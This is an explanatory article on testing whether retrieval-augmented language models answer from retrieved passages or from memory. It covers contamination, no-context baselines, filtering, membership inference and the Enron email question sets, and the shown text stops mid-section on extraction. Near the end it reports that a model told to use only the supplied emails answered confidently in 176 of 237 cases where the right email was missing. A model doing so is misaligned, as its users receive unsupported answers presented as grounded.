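# Using private and unpublished text to test whether a language model answers from retrieved passages or from memory

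## Why does a correct answer not show that the model read the passage?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. Many products built on such models first search a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question, then give the model those passages along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. People who build or buy such a system want to know whether its answers come from the documents. This is hard to tell because the model already contains a great deal of information, and an answer based on that information can match an answer from the passage word for word.

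### What the model already knows

A language model learns facts during training. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. The training program blanks out part of his name, and the model predicts the missing words. The program then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right words a little more likely. Linking Roosevelt with that date improves the prediction, so the link tends to end up in the weights. After a second round of training on plain questions and answers, the same model can give Roosevelt's date of birth without being shown a document. Parametric memory is whatever a model can reproduce or infer from its trained weights alone ("parameters" is another word for weights).

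Models learn common facts more reliably than rare ones. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions and counted, for each, the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with ten thousand. They then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and accuracy dropped most on the questions that had lost the most documents. The number of relevant documents therefore probably affects accuracy directly. Human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the rare facts are not simply harder.

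*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments that planted invented facts in the training text of small models. Accuracy climbed quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which each exposure left a small trace that faded unless the fact was repeated. A model should therefore usually retain little of a fact that occurs once, in one document, though the exact numbers from small models may not hold for large ones.

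A model may also be able to use facts from a training document that it cannot reproduce word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where the model repeats exact strings of training text, from factual memorisation, where it can use the content elsewhere, and reports that the two may arise under different conditions.

Parametric memory also goes out of date, because a model's weights don't change when the world does. Developers usually give a date for the end of a model's training data, called its knowledge cutoff. In an example from *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a model that learned that Argentina's men are football world champions was right from 2022 until Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final.

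### Search, insert, answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing text when a question is asked. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question comes in, a program turns it into a vector too and picks the passages whose vectors match it best. The program then adds these passages to the question, and the model writes an answer.

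The original system weighed the passages against one another. In one of its two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was roughly

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z, the first factor comes from the search component and the second from the language model. A simpler recipe, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tests, just puts the retrieved text and the question together in one input. In both cases the model's weights produce the answer. The passage is one influence on p(y | x, z), and everything the model learned in training is another.

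Retrieved passages can strongly affect a model's answers. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders when it searched the 2016 Wikipedia and, without retraining, 68% of the 2018 office-holders when it searched the 2018 Wikipedia. When the office-holders and the Wikipedia index came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

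A company's contracts, tickets and emails should not be in the model's training data. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that RAG lets a company use these documents without the cost of further training or the risk that a trained model will leak them. The documents stay in a separate store, and the model receives a few passages at a time.

### Two questions with the same answer

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from quiz websites for *TriviaQA*. One question asks in which country the Battle of El Alamein took place. Suppose a RAG system finds a passage about the battle and the model answers "Egypt".

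Now suppose a colleague called Dana wrote an email last Tuesday saying the sales team will hold its autumn meeting in Egypt, and nobody has recorded this anywhere else. Someone asks the system which country the team will meet in. The search finds Dana's email, and the model answers "Egypt".

The outputs are identical and both are right, but they are worth very different amounts as evidence. Let g be the chance of a right answer if the model uses the passage, and m the chance if it does not. By Bayes' rule a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model used the passage by g/m. For El Alamein both numbers are close to 1, so the factor is about 1 and an observer has learned next to nothing. For the sales meeting, a model with no access to the email would have to guess. If g is 0.9 and the guess comes off one time in fifty, the factor is 45. (The figures are made up, and m would be much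 higher for a yes/no question, or for a firm whose every meeting is in Cairo.)

A model that follows the passage on one question may ignore it on the next, so no single test can establish that the model always relies on its passages. Planting a false answer in the passage helps show which source the model used. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tested the retrieval model Atlas this way and found that it sometimes copied from the text and sometimes answered from memory. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts such as a statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but the wording of the question alone could change a single model's reliance on memory by up to 95 percentage points.

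A model can use both a retrieved passage and its memory in a single answer. When Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Hemingway, a retrieved passage seemed to steer it towards *The Sun Also Rises*, but the passages had little influence after the first word of the title. The language model on its own could finish the title from memory when given "The Sun".

### How the Wikipedia question sets wore out

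The standard tests of question answering were created when this problem hardly arose. Joshi and colleagues took about 95,000 questions from 14 quiz sites, then gathered documents that contained the answers from a web search and Wikipedia, averaging six per question. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real Google queries, such as one about the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair. They paired each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and annotators marked the paragraph with the answer, if there was one, and the short answer inside it.

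Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking them to write questions that needed both. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on. Paragraphs known to contain the information an answer requires are called gold passages. In one version of the test, a system gets the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight irrelevant ones, so the main difficulty is reading. In the other, it has to find the gold paragraphs among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

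A typical system of those years could only select its answer from the passage it was given. The neural network that Joshi and colleagues ran on TriviaQA took in a passage and returned the positions where the answer started and ended. It scored 40%, against roughly 80% for a human reader. Such a program could be right by luck, but its answer had to appear in the passage. This is why Roberts and colleagues say that models of this type cannot take a closed-book test, where no passage is provided. It hardly mattered that the text came from Wikipedia, because the program could not answer without it.

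Models that write their answers freely can be correct even when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues' RAG system answered 11.8% of questions correctly in such cases, where a system that can only select text from a passage would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, and for a user it is. In the same month, May 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA with a few example questions in its input and no documents. RAG had scored 68.0% with 21 million passages. On Natural Questions, RAG was still well ahead, at 44.5% to GPT-3's 29.9%, so the question sets did not all lose their value as tests of retrieval at the same rate.

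TriviaQA was always likely to be the first test that models could answer from memory. In a sample of 200 of its answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues found that many TriviaQA questions are about facts that appear between 100 and 100,000 times in training data. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) write in *REPLIQA* that nobody can attribute a good TriviaQA score to reading with any certainty. HotpotQA has since developed the same problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* that GPT-5 answers about half of HotpotQA's questions with no passage. They call this process "benchmark aging", since the contents of a public test keep entering the training data of later models.

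This problem is called contamination, which includes any route by which test documents, questions, answers or the facts behind them reach the model before or during the test. People often use the word only for leaked test questions. The GPT-3 team, for example, tried to remove overlaps with their test sets from the training data, but found that a bug had let some through and could not afford to train the model again. A RAG test needs the broader definition, because even if a developer deleted every TriviaQA question from the training data, the model could still answer from memory where El Alamein is.

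The old question sets are still good tests of how much a model knows when the questions are asked without documents. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" used TriviaQA this way to test GPT-3. But a score from such a test should not be taken as a measure of retrieval.

### Three things a RAG test may aim at

The confusion arises partly because "testing a RAG system" can mean checking whether the search found the right passage, whether the model used the passage it got, or whether the system as a whole gave the right answer.

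The model's memory has little effect on the search, which is scored by comparing the retrieved passages with the gold passages, without using the model's answer. Retriever recall is the share of questions for which the search returns the gold passage. Lewis and colleagues compared retrieved and gold articles on a fact-checking task and found that the top result came from a gold article in 71% of cases, and that a gold article was in the top ten in 90%. The exception is systems where the language model writes the search query. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about when the singer of Radiohead was born. A model that already knows the singer is Thom Yorke can search for him by name without first looking up who the singer is.

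Memory interferes most with testing whether the model used the passage. As the El Alamein question shows, a model that remembers the answer can be right whether or not it used the passage.

The score of the whole system is a more awkward case. The answers it counts as right are right, and if users will ask about battles and capitals, the model's memory is a legitimate part of the product. The score misleads when someone uses it to compare search methods, or to predict how the system will do on a company's own files. Let R be the retriever recall, with g and m as before. If a wrong passage neither helps nor hurts, the system's accuracy is

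R · g + (1 − R) · m.

With g = 0.9 again, on questions where memory alone gets 60% right, a system with poor search (R = 0.5) scores 75% and one with good search (R = 0.9) scores 87%. On questions where memory alone gets 2% right, they score 46% and 81%. The same improvement in search raises the score by 12 points on the first set and 35 on the second. Liu and colleagues make this complaint about the current sets, on which a system with weak search can score well because its model already remembers many of the answers.

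The formula is a simplification. On the emails in EnronQA, one search method that Ryan and colleagues tested returned the designated email for only 54.1% of questions, but GPT-4o still answered 74.9% correctly, possibly because other emails repeated the same facts. Even when memory contributes little to the answers, the search needs to be evaluated separately from the accuracy of the whole system.

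An evaluator can limit the role of memory by choosing text for which m is small, which comes from three main sources. Private text, such as email or company files, had few readers when it was written, so it is less likely to be in the training data. Text published after the knowledge cutoff should be missing from that data because it did not yet exist. Text written for the test, like the invented news stories in RepLiQA, describes people and events that no other document mentions.

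## How do evaluators measure what the model already knows?

Text that looks private or new may still be familiar to a particular model, so evaluators have to measure m rather than assume it is small. The simplest way is to ask the questions without the passages. The share the model answers correctly is its no-context, or closed-book, score.

This number is hard to interpret on its own, because 40% might be close to the best the model can do on these questions or less than half of it. Evaluators therefore compare it with the same model's scores on the same questions under other conditions.

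### The same questions under four conditions

In the full experiment, the model answers every question with no passage, with the gold passage, with a wrong passage, and with whatever the search component returns. The gold-passage score shows how well the model does when the search has succeeded. If this score is low, better search will not help, because the problem is in the model's reading, the questions or the answer key.

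The wrong-passage score shows how the model performs when search fails, and it may differ from the no-context score. Given an irrelevant passage, a model may answer from memory, copy a wrong answer from the passage, or abstain, which means replying that the answer is not in the material supplied. A page about the right person but the wrong year is more likely to mislead the model than a random page, which it can easily disregard, and search components tend to return such near matches when they fail to find the right page. The best wrong passage to use is therefore probably the highest-ranked one that lacks the answer.

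Liu and colleagues use two of these conditions to judge a question set. Leakage error is the no-context score, which should be low. Answerability is the gold-passage score minus the no-context score, which should be high. They tested three models on samples from three public sets whose questions require combining facts: 74 questions from HotpotQA, 70 from 2WikiMultihopQA (their tables call it WikiHop), and 100 from QASC, a multiple-choice set about school science.

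| Question set | Model | No passage (leakage error) | Gold passage | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 83.8% | 33.8 points |
| HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 93.2% | 47.3 points |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 81.1% | 50.0 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5 | 62.9% | 82.9% | 20.0 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.6% | 92.9% | 54.3 points |
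| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 81.4% | 41.4 points |
| QASC | GPT-5 | 75.0% | 93.0% | 18.0 points |
| QASC | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 99.0% | 17.0 points |
| QASC | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0% | 98.0% | 21.0 points |

The samples are small, and a score of 50% on 74 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's 24-point lead on 2WikiMultihopQA probably isn't. Even allowing for the margins, every no-context score in the table is too high for a test that is supposed to need documents.

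A high leakage error limits answerability, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Claude scored 82% on QASC without the passages, so they could add at most 18 points, and they added 17. Answerability can also be low because a model can't answer most of the questions even with the right passage. A model that scores 10% without the passage and 30% with it gains the same 20 points as GPT-5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but for a different reason. Readers need both scores as well as the difference to tell these cases apart.

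When a model scores high without context, different retrieval systems should also produce similar scores. Liu and colleagues ran four retrieval systems on each dataset and report that all four came within three points of one another on HotpotQA. That holds with GPT-5 (83.8% to 86.5%), but with Claude and with Gemini the range was about nine points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the range with GPT-5 was nearly 19 points, although GPT-5 remembered more of that dataset. Memory seems to hide differences between retrieval systems less reliably than expected, possibly because a bad passage can make a model abandon an answer it knew.

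A model can score higher with retrieved passages than with the gold passages, so the gold-passage score is not a strict ceiling. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5 scored 90.0% with passages from a system called HippoRAG and 82.9% with the gold passages. The difference is five answers out of 70, so it may be luck, or the additional passages may have contained something useful.

### When search lowers the score

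The accuracy formula given earlier, R · g + (1 − R) · m, assumed that a wrong passage neither helps nor hurts. To drop that assumption, replace m in the formula with the wrong-passage score, w. Expected accuracy with search is then

R · g + (1 − R) · w.

Search is worth having only if this is higher than m. Setting the two equal and solving for R gives the break-even recall:

R = (m − w) / (g − w).

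A model might score 0.60 with no passage, 0.90 with the gold passage and 0.30 with a wrong one. The break-even recall is then (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so if the search finds the gold passage for fewer than half the questions, the system does worse than the model alone. On text the model has never seen, the scores might be 0.02 with no passage, 0.90 with the gold passage and 0.01 with a wrong one, and a recall of about 1% is enough to break even. Ryan and colleagues ran a similar calibration experiment on EnronQA's emails.

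Retrieval can make a model's answers less accurate than giving it no passage at all. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions and passages from scratch, as a comparison for their own method. On one set of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35% right with no passage and 73% with the gold passage, but only 23% with the passages retrieved by a system called OG-RAG.

The break-even formula assumes that retrieval is equally likely to succeed whether or not the model could have answered the question from memory. This is doubtful, because well-known subjects appear in many documents, which makes a model more likely to recall them and probably also makes them easier for a search to find.

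In the example above, suppose there are 100 questions and the model knows the answers to 60. With the gold passage, it gets those 60 right and 30 of the other 40. With a wrong passage, it gets 30 of the 60 right and none of the other 40. The three scores are still 0.60, 0.90 and 0.30. If the search finds gold passages for the questions the model already knows first, it has to find all 60 before the system scores as well as the model alone. It needs only 40 if it starts with the questions the model doesn't know.

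A second assumption, that a gold passage among many others is as good as a gold passage alone, did not hold in *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026). Its test has 24 invented case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Many of the questions need several entries from a file. When the search returned every necessary entry among its 50 passages, the models got 20.6% right. On the same questions, they got 36.1% right when given only the necessary entries. If the extra passages cut the 0.90 in the example to 0.75, the break-even recall rises from 50% to 67%.

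The models got only 1.3% of questions right when the search had missed at least one necessary entry. This figure approximates a wrong-passage score, but the questions where the search failed may have been harder than those where it succeeded. Giving the models a wrong passage for every question avoids this problem. Moharir and colleagues also told the models to answer only from the excerpts, and a prompt that let them answer from memory might have produced a higher figure.

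### What subtraction leaves open

It is tempting to read answerability as the share of answers that came from the passages. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right without passages and 70 with them, and that the passages cause it to lose 5 it had right before. The full result is:

| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong without passages | 35 | 25 |

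The net gain of 30 consists of 35 gains and 5 losses. The model gives the other 35 correct answers with or without the passages. As with El Alamein, these may come from the passage or from memory. The model needed the passages for 35 of its 70 correct answers but may have drawn all 70 from them, and subtracting one score from the other cannot show how many it did.

Even the 35 gains don't prove that the model took the whole answer from the passage, since a passage may only prompt the model's memory, as in Lewis and colleagues' Hemingway clue. Some gains and losses will also be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

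Total scores alone often aren't enough to determine how many questions a model gets right both with and without the passage, but they do set limits. Claude answered 82 of the 100 QASC questions correctly with no passage and 99 with the gold passage. It missed only one question with the passage, so it must have answered at least 81 correctly both times. GPT-5 answered 37 of 74 HotpotQA questions correctly with no passage and 62 with it, so it answered between 25 and 37 correctly both times. An evaluator who keeps the results for each question can report the exact number. Finding out whether the model drew on the passage or its memory for those questions requires a different test, such as planting a false answer in the passage.

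### What pushes the no-context score up or down

The no-context score depends partly on how the evaluator asks and marks the questions. Guessing raises it. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among n options for the rest, it scores

k + (1 − k) / n.

Each QASC question has eight options, so a model that knew nothing would still score 12.5% by guessing, and on yes/no questions it would score 50%. By this formula, GPT-5's 75% on QASC corresponds to knowing about 71% of the answers, so blind guessing explains very little of its score. But the options can also help a model rule out silly answers, or recognise a right one that it could not have come up with itself.

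Moharir and colleagues penalize wrong answers to discourage guessing. On their single-answer questions, which have six options, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 0.2 points and an abstention earns nothing. Random guessing therefore earns (1/6) · 1 − (5/6) · 0.2 = 0 points on average. They also report accuracy without the penalty.

In the no-context condition, Moharir and colleagues tell the model to rely on what it knows and to abstain unless it is confident. This is reasonable for detecting firm knowledge, but abstentions lower the score, so a model that abstains often will score lower than one that knows as much but abstains less. This may explain Claude's results in the table above. It was 24 points behind GPT-5 on 2WikiMultihopQA but 7 ahead on QASC, where it only had to pick an option. Whether abstention caused the difference can't be determined from the scores. An evaluator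 who wants to know the most a model might remember should ask for its best guess every time.

The marking method can matter as much as the model. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, marked one DeepSeek system's answers in three ways:

- Exact match, which accepts only the wording in the answer key, gave 37.2%.
- F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, gave 49.1%.
- A language model that judged whether the meaning was right gave 57.9%.

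If the answer key has "Thom Yorke" and the reply is "Thomas Edward Yorke", exact match gives 0, F1 gives 0.4, and a judge model should give full marks. The judge in this case was a DeepSeek model and may have scored its own answers too generously. Moharir and colleagues average the scores of two judges from different companies to guard against that.

Strict marking probably lowers scores most when the model answers without a passage. A model that has the passage can copy its wording, which is often the wording in the answer key. Without the passage, the model has to choose its own form of a name or date. Part of the passage's apparent benefit may therefore come only from a closer match with the key. A program that checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply is too lenient, because a reply that lists five candidates can pass.

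Giving a model several attempts at each question raises its score if one success is enough. A model with chance p of being right on each of N independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For blind guesses among eight options, three attempts raise the chance of success from 12.5% to 33%. Averaging the attempts, as Cai and colleagues do over four runs, reduces noise without changing the expected score. Counting any success makes sense for an evaluator who wants to detect every trace of memory, but a no-context score based on the best of three attempts cannot fairly be subtracted from a gold-passage score based on one.

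### Removing the questions that models can already answer

Many evaluators use the no-context test as a filter. Moharir and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all 1,604 of their questions without the case files, and dropped any question that at least two of the three models answered correctly. This removed 190 questions, or 11.8%, and left 1,414. Liu and colleagues are stricter with the rewritten questions in their SeedRG sets. They ask each question three times and reject it if any reply contains the right answer.

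After filtering, a low no-context score from the same models shows very little about what they already know, because the evaluator has removed the questions they answered correctly without context. GPT-5.1 got 4.1% of RECON's remaining questions right with no case file, and Moharir and colleagues themselves call such scores a "downward-biased floor by construction".

The bias appears even if the models are only guessing. If three models guess independently among six options, at least two will be right by luck on 16 of every 216 questions, about 7%, and the filter will remove those questions. Each model's score then falls from 16.7% on the full set to 12.5% on the remaining questions. A model that was not used for filtering gives a fairer estimate, but it may have been trained on many of the same web pages, so some of the bias is likely to remain.

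Filters can also miss many questions that a model can answer from memory. Cai and colleagues removed 256 of 4,125 questions because the model controlling their search system had answered them without searching. Without search, DeepSeek still answered 36.7% of the remaining 3,869 correctly by exact match. A model may well search for something it already knows, so its decision to search is poor evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

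Filtering changes the subject matter too. It removes questions about famous people and questions with easily guessed answers, leaving the obscure ones, so a system's score on the filtered set may not predict how well it will answer users' questions. The filter also only applies to the models the evaluator tested, and a later model may know some of the answers.

### Looking in the training data

The other kind of check looks for the test in the training data. The usual method is to search for matching n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the developers split each test item into question, answer and passage, and indexed every run of eight tokens. When a training document contained one of these runs, a program extended the match as far as possible and scored it, giving rare sequences more weight. The developers then removed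 the contaminated documents for the 18 tests they report. They add that a paraphrased or translated item "will not be found".

In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search, comparing the training data for their small decision-making models with 231 public test items. The program caught the known matches they used to check it and flagged nothing else. But they acknowledge that this result rules out little. Five items were too short to check, and the search could not detect paraphrases, translations, or new items made from the same template. The larger model that supplied some of their training labels might also have seen the test, in which case knowledge of the test could have passed to the smaller models without any of its text appearing in the data.

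Such searches can miss most duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They searched all of the data from its later training stages and a 1% sample of the rest for documents close in meaning to test items. A language model then judged whether each document posed or solved essentially the same problem as the test item. They found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in the programming test CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short coding exercises. No standard method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All the methods together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

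The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the test includes exercises such as flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain. But the result carries over to factual questions, where the problem may be worse, because a model can learn where El Alamein is from a sentence that shares no run of eight words with the question. Test questions also get into training data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the logic test ZebraLogic, word for word, in one of Olmo's training sets, a mistake the developers have since corrected.

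A document that was not in the training data can also share word sequences with it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared documents held out of a training collection with the collection itself. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia text also occurred in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in the held-out biomedical papers. Stock phrases and quotations are enough to produce this overlap. Conversely, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes purpose-built training sets that led a model to complete a text word for word although they shared no n-gram with it.

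Outsiders usually can't run an overlap search because they don't have the training data. They can instead use membership inference to try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a text was in that data. The model should assign a higher probability to a text it was trained on than to a similar text that wasn't in its training data. The tester computes a score based on this and sets a threshold for classifying the text. Most methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many commercial services don't provide, but *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a version that needs only the text the model generates.

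In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these methods on OLMo 2 models, which also have public training data. They matched training texts with unseen ones of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best methods reached 0.68, and the average for methods that need no labelled examples was 0.58. Web pages averaged 0.56 and academic papers 0.52. One set of school maths problems reached 0.71, but the documents in a RAG test usually resemble web pages much more than maths exercises.

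Shi and colleagues then repeated the test without the careful matching, and individual scores changed by as much as 0.42, some up and some down. This casts doubt on earlier, more encouraging results. Several older collections used pages from before 2017 as the training texts and pages from after 2023 as the unseen ones, and a method can do well on those by distinguishing old writing from new. An evaluator who compares last month's news with old Wikipedia pages would have the same problem.

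*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detection methods on models that had seen the test questions. It reports that later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems, can further hide the evidence of contamination.

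## Is private email really absent from training data?

Few companies let outsiders read their email. The main exception is Enron, a Texas energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. In 2003, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released more than 600,000 messages from 158 Enron mailboxes during its investigation of energy markets in the western states, and researchers have used them ever since.

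The senders wrote for a few colleagues, and as Ryan and colleagues point out, not all of them were guilty of a crime. A cleaned version from 2015, which leaves out some mail at the request of the people involved, contains 517,401 messages from 150 mailboxes. The mail was private when it was written, but anyone collecting training data has been able to download it for about twenty years.

*Reasoning Over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (Arora, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConcurrentQA, a question set built from Enron emails and Wikipedia. Its questions are multi-hop, meaning a system has to find one document before it can look for the next. One question is how many shares are owned by the agency that manages pensions and health benefits for California's public employees. A Wikipedia page identifies the agency as CalPERS, and an Enron email gives the number, 2.6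 million.

Arora and colleagues were mainly interested in keeping company secrets. A system that reads a private email and then uses its text to search a public website reveals that text to whoever runs the site. Searching the public documents first avoids this, but they found that the restriction could lower a system's performance by 19% or more. They had first split HotpotQA's Wikipedia articles at random into "public" and "private" halves. They turned to real email because both halves had the same style and subjects, which is unrealistic.

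ConcurrentQA only partly tests whether a model answers from retrieved passages, because the model may remember the Wikipedia half of a question. The dataset has about 18,400 questions and, according to Ryan and colleagues, draws on a single inbox.

### Half a million questions about old email

EnronQA covers all 150 mailboxes and uses email alone. Ryan and colleagues began by cutting the corpus to about a fifth of its size:

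| Step | Change | Emails left |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 version of the corpus | | 517,401 |
| Remove near-duplicates | −289,303 | 228,098 |
| Remove emails that appear whole inside another | −35,339 | 192,759 |
| Remove very short, very long or low-quality emails | −89,246 | 103,513 |
| Remove emails not clearly in English | −349 | 103,164 |
| Remove sexual or otherwise unsuitable emails | −149 | 103,015 |
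| Remove toxic emails | −412 | 102,603 |
| Put back emails that ConcurrentQA uses | +1,035 | 103,638 |

More than half of the corpus was near-copies, such as daily subscription emails that were almost identical. The quality step kept emails of 50 to 1,000 words and removed most automated logs and reports.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then wrote questions about each email. Every question had to pass four checks, and when a question failed any of them, the model rewrote it and tried again. Each finished question took 10 to 50 calls to a language model.

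The specificity check tests whether a question points to one email. A search program collects ten similar emails, including the right one, and Llama has to pick the one that answers the question. "Where will the team meet?" would fail at any company that holds many meetings. A rewritten question might add that the email came from Dana and that the meeting is in autumn.

For objectivity, Llama and a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, both answer the question with the email in the prompt. If a judge model finds that the answers agree, Llama's becomes the answer key. Two models can misread an email in the same way, so some answer keys are probably wrong.

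In the groundedness check, Llama and Mixtral try each question again without the email, and the question passes only if neither gives the answer in the key. This should filter out questions that the models can answer from memory or by an easy guess.

Last, Llama applies a list of rules to classify the question as high quality or not. Its classification matched the human one for 85% of 20 test questions. But the two people who rated those questions often disagreed (their ratings had a correlation of 0.5), and a third had to settle the differences, so the human ratings were a fairly loose standard.

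Llama also wrote a reworded version of every question. Ryan and colleagues dropped the 265 questions for which no rewording led to the same answer, leaving 528,304.

### Does better search raise the score?

On a good retrieval test, a system that finds more of the right documents should score noticeably higher. Ryan and colleagues checked this for EnronQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered first with no document, then with either the right document or a random one from the same collection. They simulated search components with any recall from 0 to 1 by changing how often the model got the right document. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

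Without a document, the model got under 5% of the EnronQA questions right. Search beat no search only when recall was above about 0.5 on Natural Questions and about 0.85 on TriviaQA, so a search component that found the right TriviaQA document 80% of the time would have made the system worse than the model alone. On EnronQA, adding a document helped at every level of recall, and each extra point of recall raised accuracy by nearly 0.6 points.

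The break-even figures depend on the prompt as well as on the model's memory. They are high because, when given a random document, the model failed to answer questions it could have answered without one. Ryan and colleagues had tuned the prompt with only the right documents, so the tuning did not prepare the model to ignore a wrong one. A prompt that told the model to fall back on memory would probably have lowered the break-even recall on TriviaQA. Real search errors might have raised it, because near matches mislead a model more than random pages do.

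The 0.6 figure could also have been higher. If giving Llama a random email is about the same as giving it none, the figure implies that Llama answered only 60% to 65% of the questions correctly with the right email. The same model later scored 77.1% with five emails from a real search. Ryan and colleagues had tuned the prompts for the first experiment on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain part of the gap. The extra emails may also have contained the answer.

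### Why keyword search did so well

For their main results, Ryan and colleagues searched all 103,638 emails and gave the model the top five. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It put the right email in the top five for 87.5% of questions. ColBERTv2, a neural method that compares meanings, did so for only 54.1%.

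With BM25, Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.1% of the questions correctly, Llama 3.1 70B 77.1% and GPT-4o 81.2%. When the model first turned the question into a search query, GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, the larger Llama's rose by about three points and the smaller one's fell by six.

The specificity check probably explains BM25's success. A question that has to single out one email among ten similar ones will usually contain names, dates or project titles from that email, and BM25 gives more weight to rare words like these. People who half remember an email don't ask such specific questions, so a company that chose its search method based on these results might find that it works less well than expected.

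In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 400 EnronQA questions in several styles, without changing the information requested, to test how much the wording matters. When they buried the request in chatter, BM25's recall fell by 28 points and answer accuracy fell by 26. SPLADE, a neural method that learns which words matter, lost almost no recall.

Their experiment also tested newer models. With SPLADE and the original wording, GPT-5.6 Terra got 92.8% right, GPT-5.4 mini 91.2% and Kimi K2.6 90.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the 81.2% for GPT-4o, because Chen and colleagues searched only the relevant user's inbox. The median inbox had 273 emails, which made finding the right email much easier.

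Chen and colleagues examined 118 answers, across all the styles of request, that were marked wrong even though GPT-5.6 Terra had been given the right email. Of these, 21 were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key or overly strict marking. A score in the low nineties may therefore be close to the highest possible on these questions.

The model's behavior when the search failed is more relevant to memory. Its instructions were to use only the emails supplied. In 237 cases where the right email was missing, it reported this in 55, hedged in 6 and answered confidently in 176.

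The model answered a few questions correctly without the right email. On the original wording, SPLADE missed the right email for about 26 of the 400 questions. The model gave 29 wrong answers, including 9 where it had the right email. The other 20 were among the misses, so it answered about 6 of those questions correctly. Another email in the inbox may have repeated the fact, or the model may have guessed or remembered it. Running the same questions with no context would help separate these explanations.

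### Enron's mail in a training set

At least some models have been trained on the Enron emails. The Pile, a public training corpus from 2020, combines 22 collections of text, including the Enron corpus. Two families of open models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, were trained on the Pile.

Researchers can test what a model trained on emails has retained by trying to extract the text. They give the model the first 50 tokens of an email from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In greedy extraction, the model always picks the most likely next token, so each prompt produces only one continuation, which either matches the original or doesn't.

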